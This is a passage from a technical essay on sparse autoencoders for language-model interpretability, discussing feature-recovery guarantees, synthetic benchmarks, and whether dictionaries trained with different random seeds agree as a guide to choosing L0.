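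Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, prove that some or all of the original directions can be recovered from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition or its size is overestimated. This is more encouraging for SAEs, since nobody knows the right width. But the theorem concerns the dictionaries that give the sparsest codes, and gradient descent may not find one.

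#### A training method with a proof

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a particular training method recovers every feature if the data come from their statistical model and meet certain conditions. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features with non-negative values, and that the encoder and decoder share the same directions. The method adjusts each latent's bias during training to keep its activations suitably sparse. The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, directly controls how often latents fire.

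In their synthetic test, TopK's recovery of 128 features fell from 98.4% at $K = 20$ to 23.4% at $K = 50$. A feature counted as recovered if a latent's alignment with it reached 0.9, so many of the lost features could still have had a latent that resembled them. A moderate increase in $K$ can therefore sharply reduce recovery, but the result gives little guidance for language models because 50 active latents is 39% of the number of features in the test. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the same proportion would be about 12,800.

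Group Bias Adaptation had a similar weakness. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it recovered every feature when its target frequencies covered the true ones, but 3.9% of features when they didn't. The method replaces the choice of $K$ with assumptions about how often features activate, so a correct average L0 alone wouldn't be enough.

### Recovery in larger synthetic data

*SynthSAEBench* allows a direct comparison between the limits and what SAEs learn. For its 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the average-case formula gives a limit of about 125 active features, well above the true L0 of 34. The coherence guarantee covers only three active features, because a typical feature has a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

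If the average-case formula is roughly right for these data, someone who knew the features could usually decode which ones were active. Yet the SAEs' F1 scores never rose above about 0.88. The supervised classifiers reached 0.97 (precision 0.98, recall 0.97), though they too use a single weighted sum and a cut-off. A good one-step encoder therefore exists for these features but SAE training doesn't find it, so the SAEs' one-step encoders don't fully explain their lower scores.

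One reason is that the dictionaries have room for only a quarter of the features, and the rest act as structured noise.

The Matryoshka design got worse at the low end of the L0 range, apparently because more of its latents died and not because low L0 is fundamentally unsuitable for it. Making feature strengths more variable improved the latents' directions but made their firing less accurate, since weak features became harder to distinguish from interference.

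In the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, inputs had 20 active features on average, above the formula's limit of about 14 for data of that size. Most inputs were therefore too dense for basis pursuit to decode reliably. TopK still recovered nearly every direction when all features were equally common, perhaps because errors on individual inputs average out over many examples. Being below the decoding limit is therefore not enough for an SAE to learn the right dictionary, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either.

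### Agreement between random seeds

If the data determine the dictionary, SAEs trained on the same language model from different random weights should end up with the same latents.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random seed often don't learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward (MLP) layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and with several SAE designs. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

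Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They pair the latents of two dictionaries $A$ and $B$ one to one, choosing the matching $\pi$ that maximises the average similarity:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\cos\left(\mathbf{d}^{A}_i, \mathbf{d}^{B}_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents for layer 8 of Pythia-160M scored 0.80, and TopK and BatchTopK agreed more than the other designs, including ReLU.

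The two papers measure different things, so their main figures are compatible. An average similarity of 0.80 is possible even if many latents have no real counterpart. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, about 17% of pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Their dictionaries were also one-eighth as wide as Paulo and Belrose's. The disagreement about TopK is harder to explain, but Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement, while Paulo and Belrose compared designs at the same sparsity. TopK could show more agreement than ReLU when each is at its best setting, but less at a setting that suits ReLU.

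#### Whether agreement peaks at some L0

Song and colleagues expect agreement between runs to fall when $k$ is too large or too small. If $k$ is too large, several sets of latents can reconstruct the same activation, and each run may choose a different one. If $k$ is too small, the latents represent concepts inconsistently. They propose choosing the $k$ at which agreement peaks. Reconstruction error can't be used this way because it keeps falling as $k$ rises. Their method resembles the search for the lowest decoder similarity in *Sparse but Wrong*, but it compares runs.

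The appeal of such a peak is that it wouldn't depend on labelled concepts or on a language model's judgement of descriptions. But it could move for reasons unrelated to the correct number of features. In the Pythia dictionaries, latents that fired more often were more likely to have a close match in another run:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to match |
|---|---|---|
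| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

At a fixed width, raising L0 makes the average latent fire more often, so agreement could rise simply because there are more examples of each latent. Judging by the middle rows, this effect might add 0.01 to 0.02 to agreement with each doubling of L0. Over the whole range from 20 to 640, it could add up to 0.1, enough to move a shallow peak.

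A dictionary's width also affects how closely separate runs agree. In a synthetic test with 80 features, a dictionary of 160 latents had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the agreement between two runs was only 0.77. The spare latents gave each run several good ways to represent the same feature, so low agreement doesn't always mean that the latents are wrong.

#### Repeatable latents that are wrong

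High agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents are right, either. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, but they are usually hard to interpret. Absorption and feature mixing could also recur in every run, because they result from the training loss and correlations in the data. If every run adds the same negative Harry Potter component to its latent for French poetry, the runs will agree perfectly on the wrong direction. In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement was a good guide to how similar the latents were to the true features. But their basic test picks the active features at random, so it has none of the strong correlations that could push every run towards the same mixture.

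A readable description doesn't establish what a latent means. A language model rated the descriptions of matched latents 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning when the latents had very similar directions, and 1.7 for the least similar pairs. Latents that recur therefore tend to get the same description, but that description could be equally incomplete in both runs. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that recurrence alone doesn't validate a latent's meaning.

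*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds that a latent can fail to recur even when another run covers the same region of activation space with different directions. Both runs then capture the same information, but how they divide it into latents is partly arbitrary. The dense latents in Gemma behave this way. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE can work well without learning reproducible features.

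I think agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds is more useful for rejecting an L0 than for choosing one. If most latents change with the seed, a researcher shouldn't treat each one as a feature of the language model, however readable it is. If the latents stay the same, they could be real features or mistakes that recur across seeds.

*SynthSAEBench* would be a good way to measure how often the peak in agreement between dictionaries is misleading. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have already trained five seeds of each design at every L0 they tested, on data with correlations and hierarchies. Comparing the five dictionaries with one another, and then with the true features, would show whether agreement is highest at the L0 that gives the best directions, the L0 that gives the most accurate firing, or neither.
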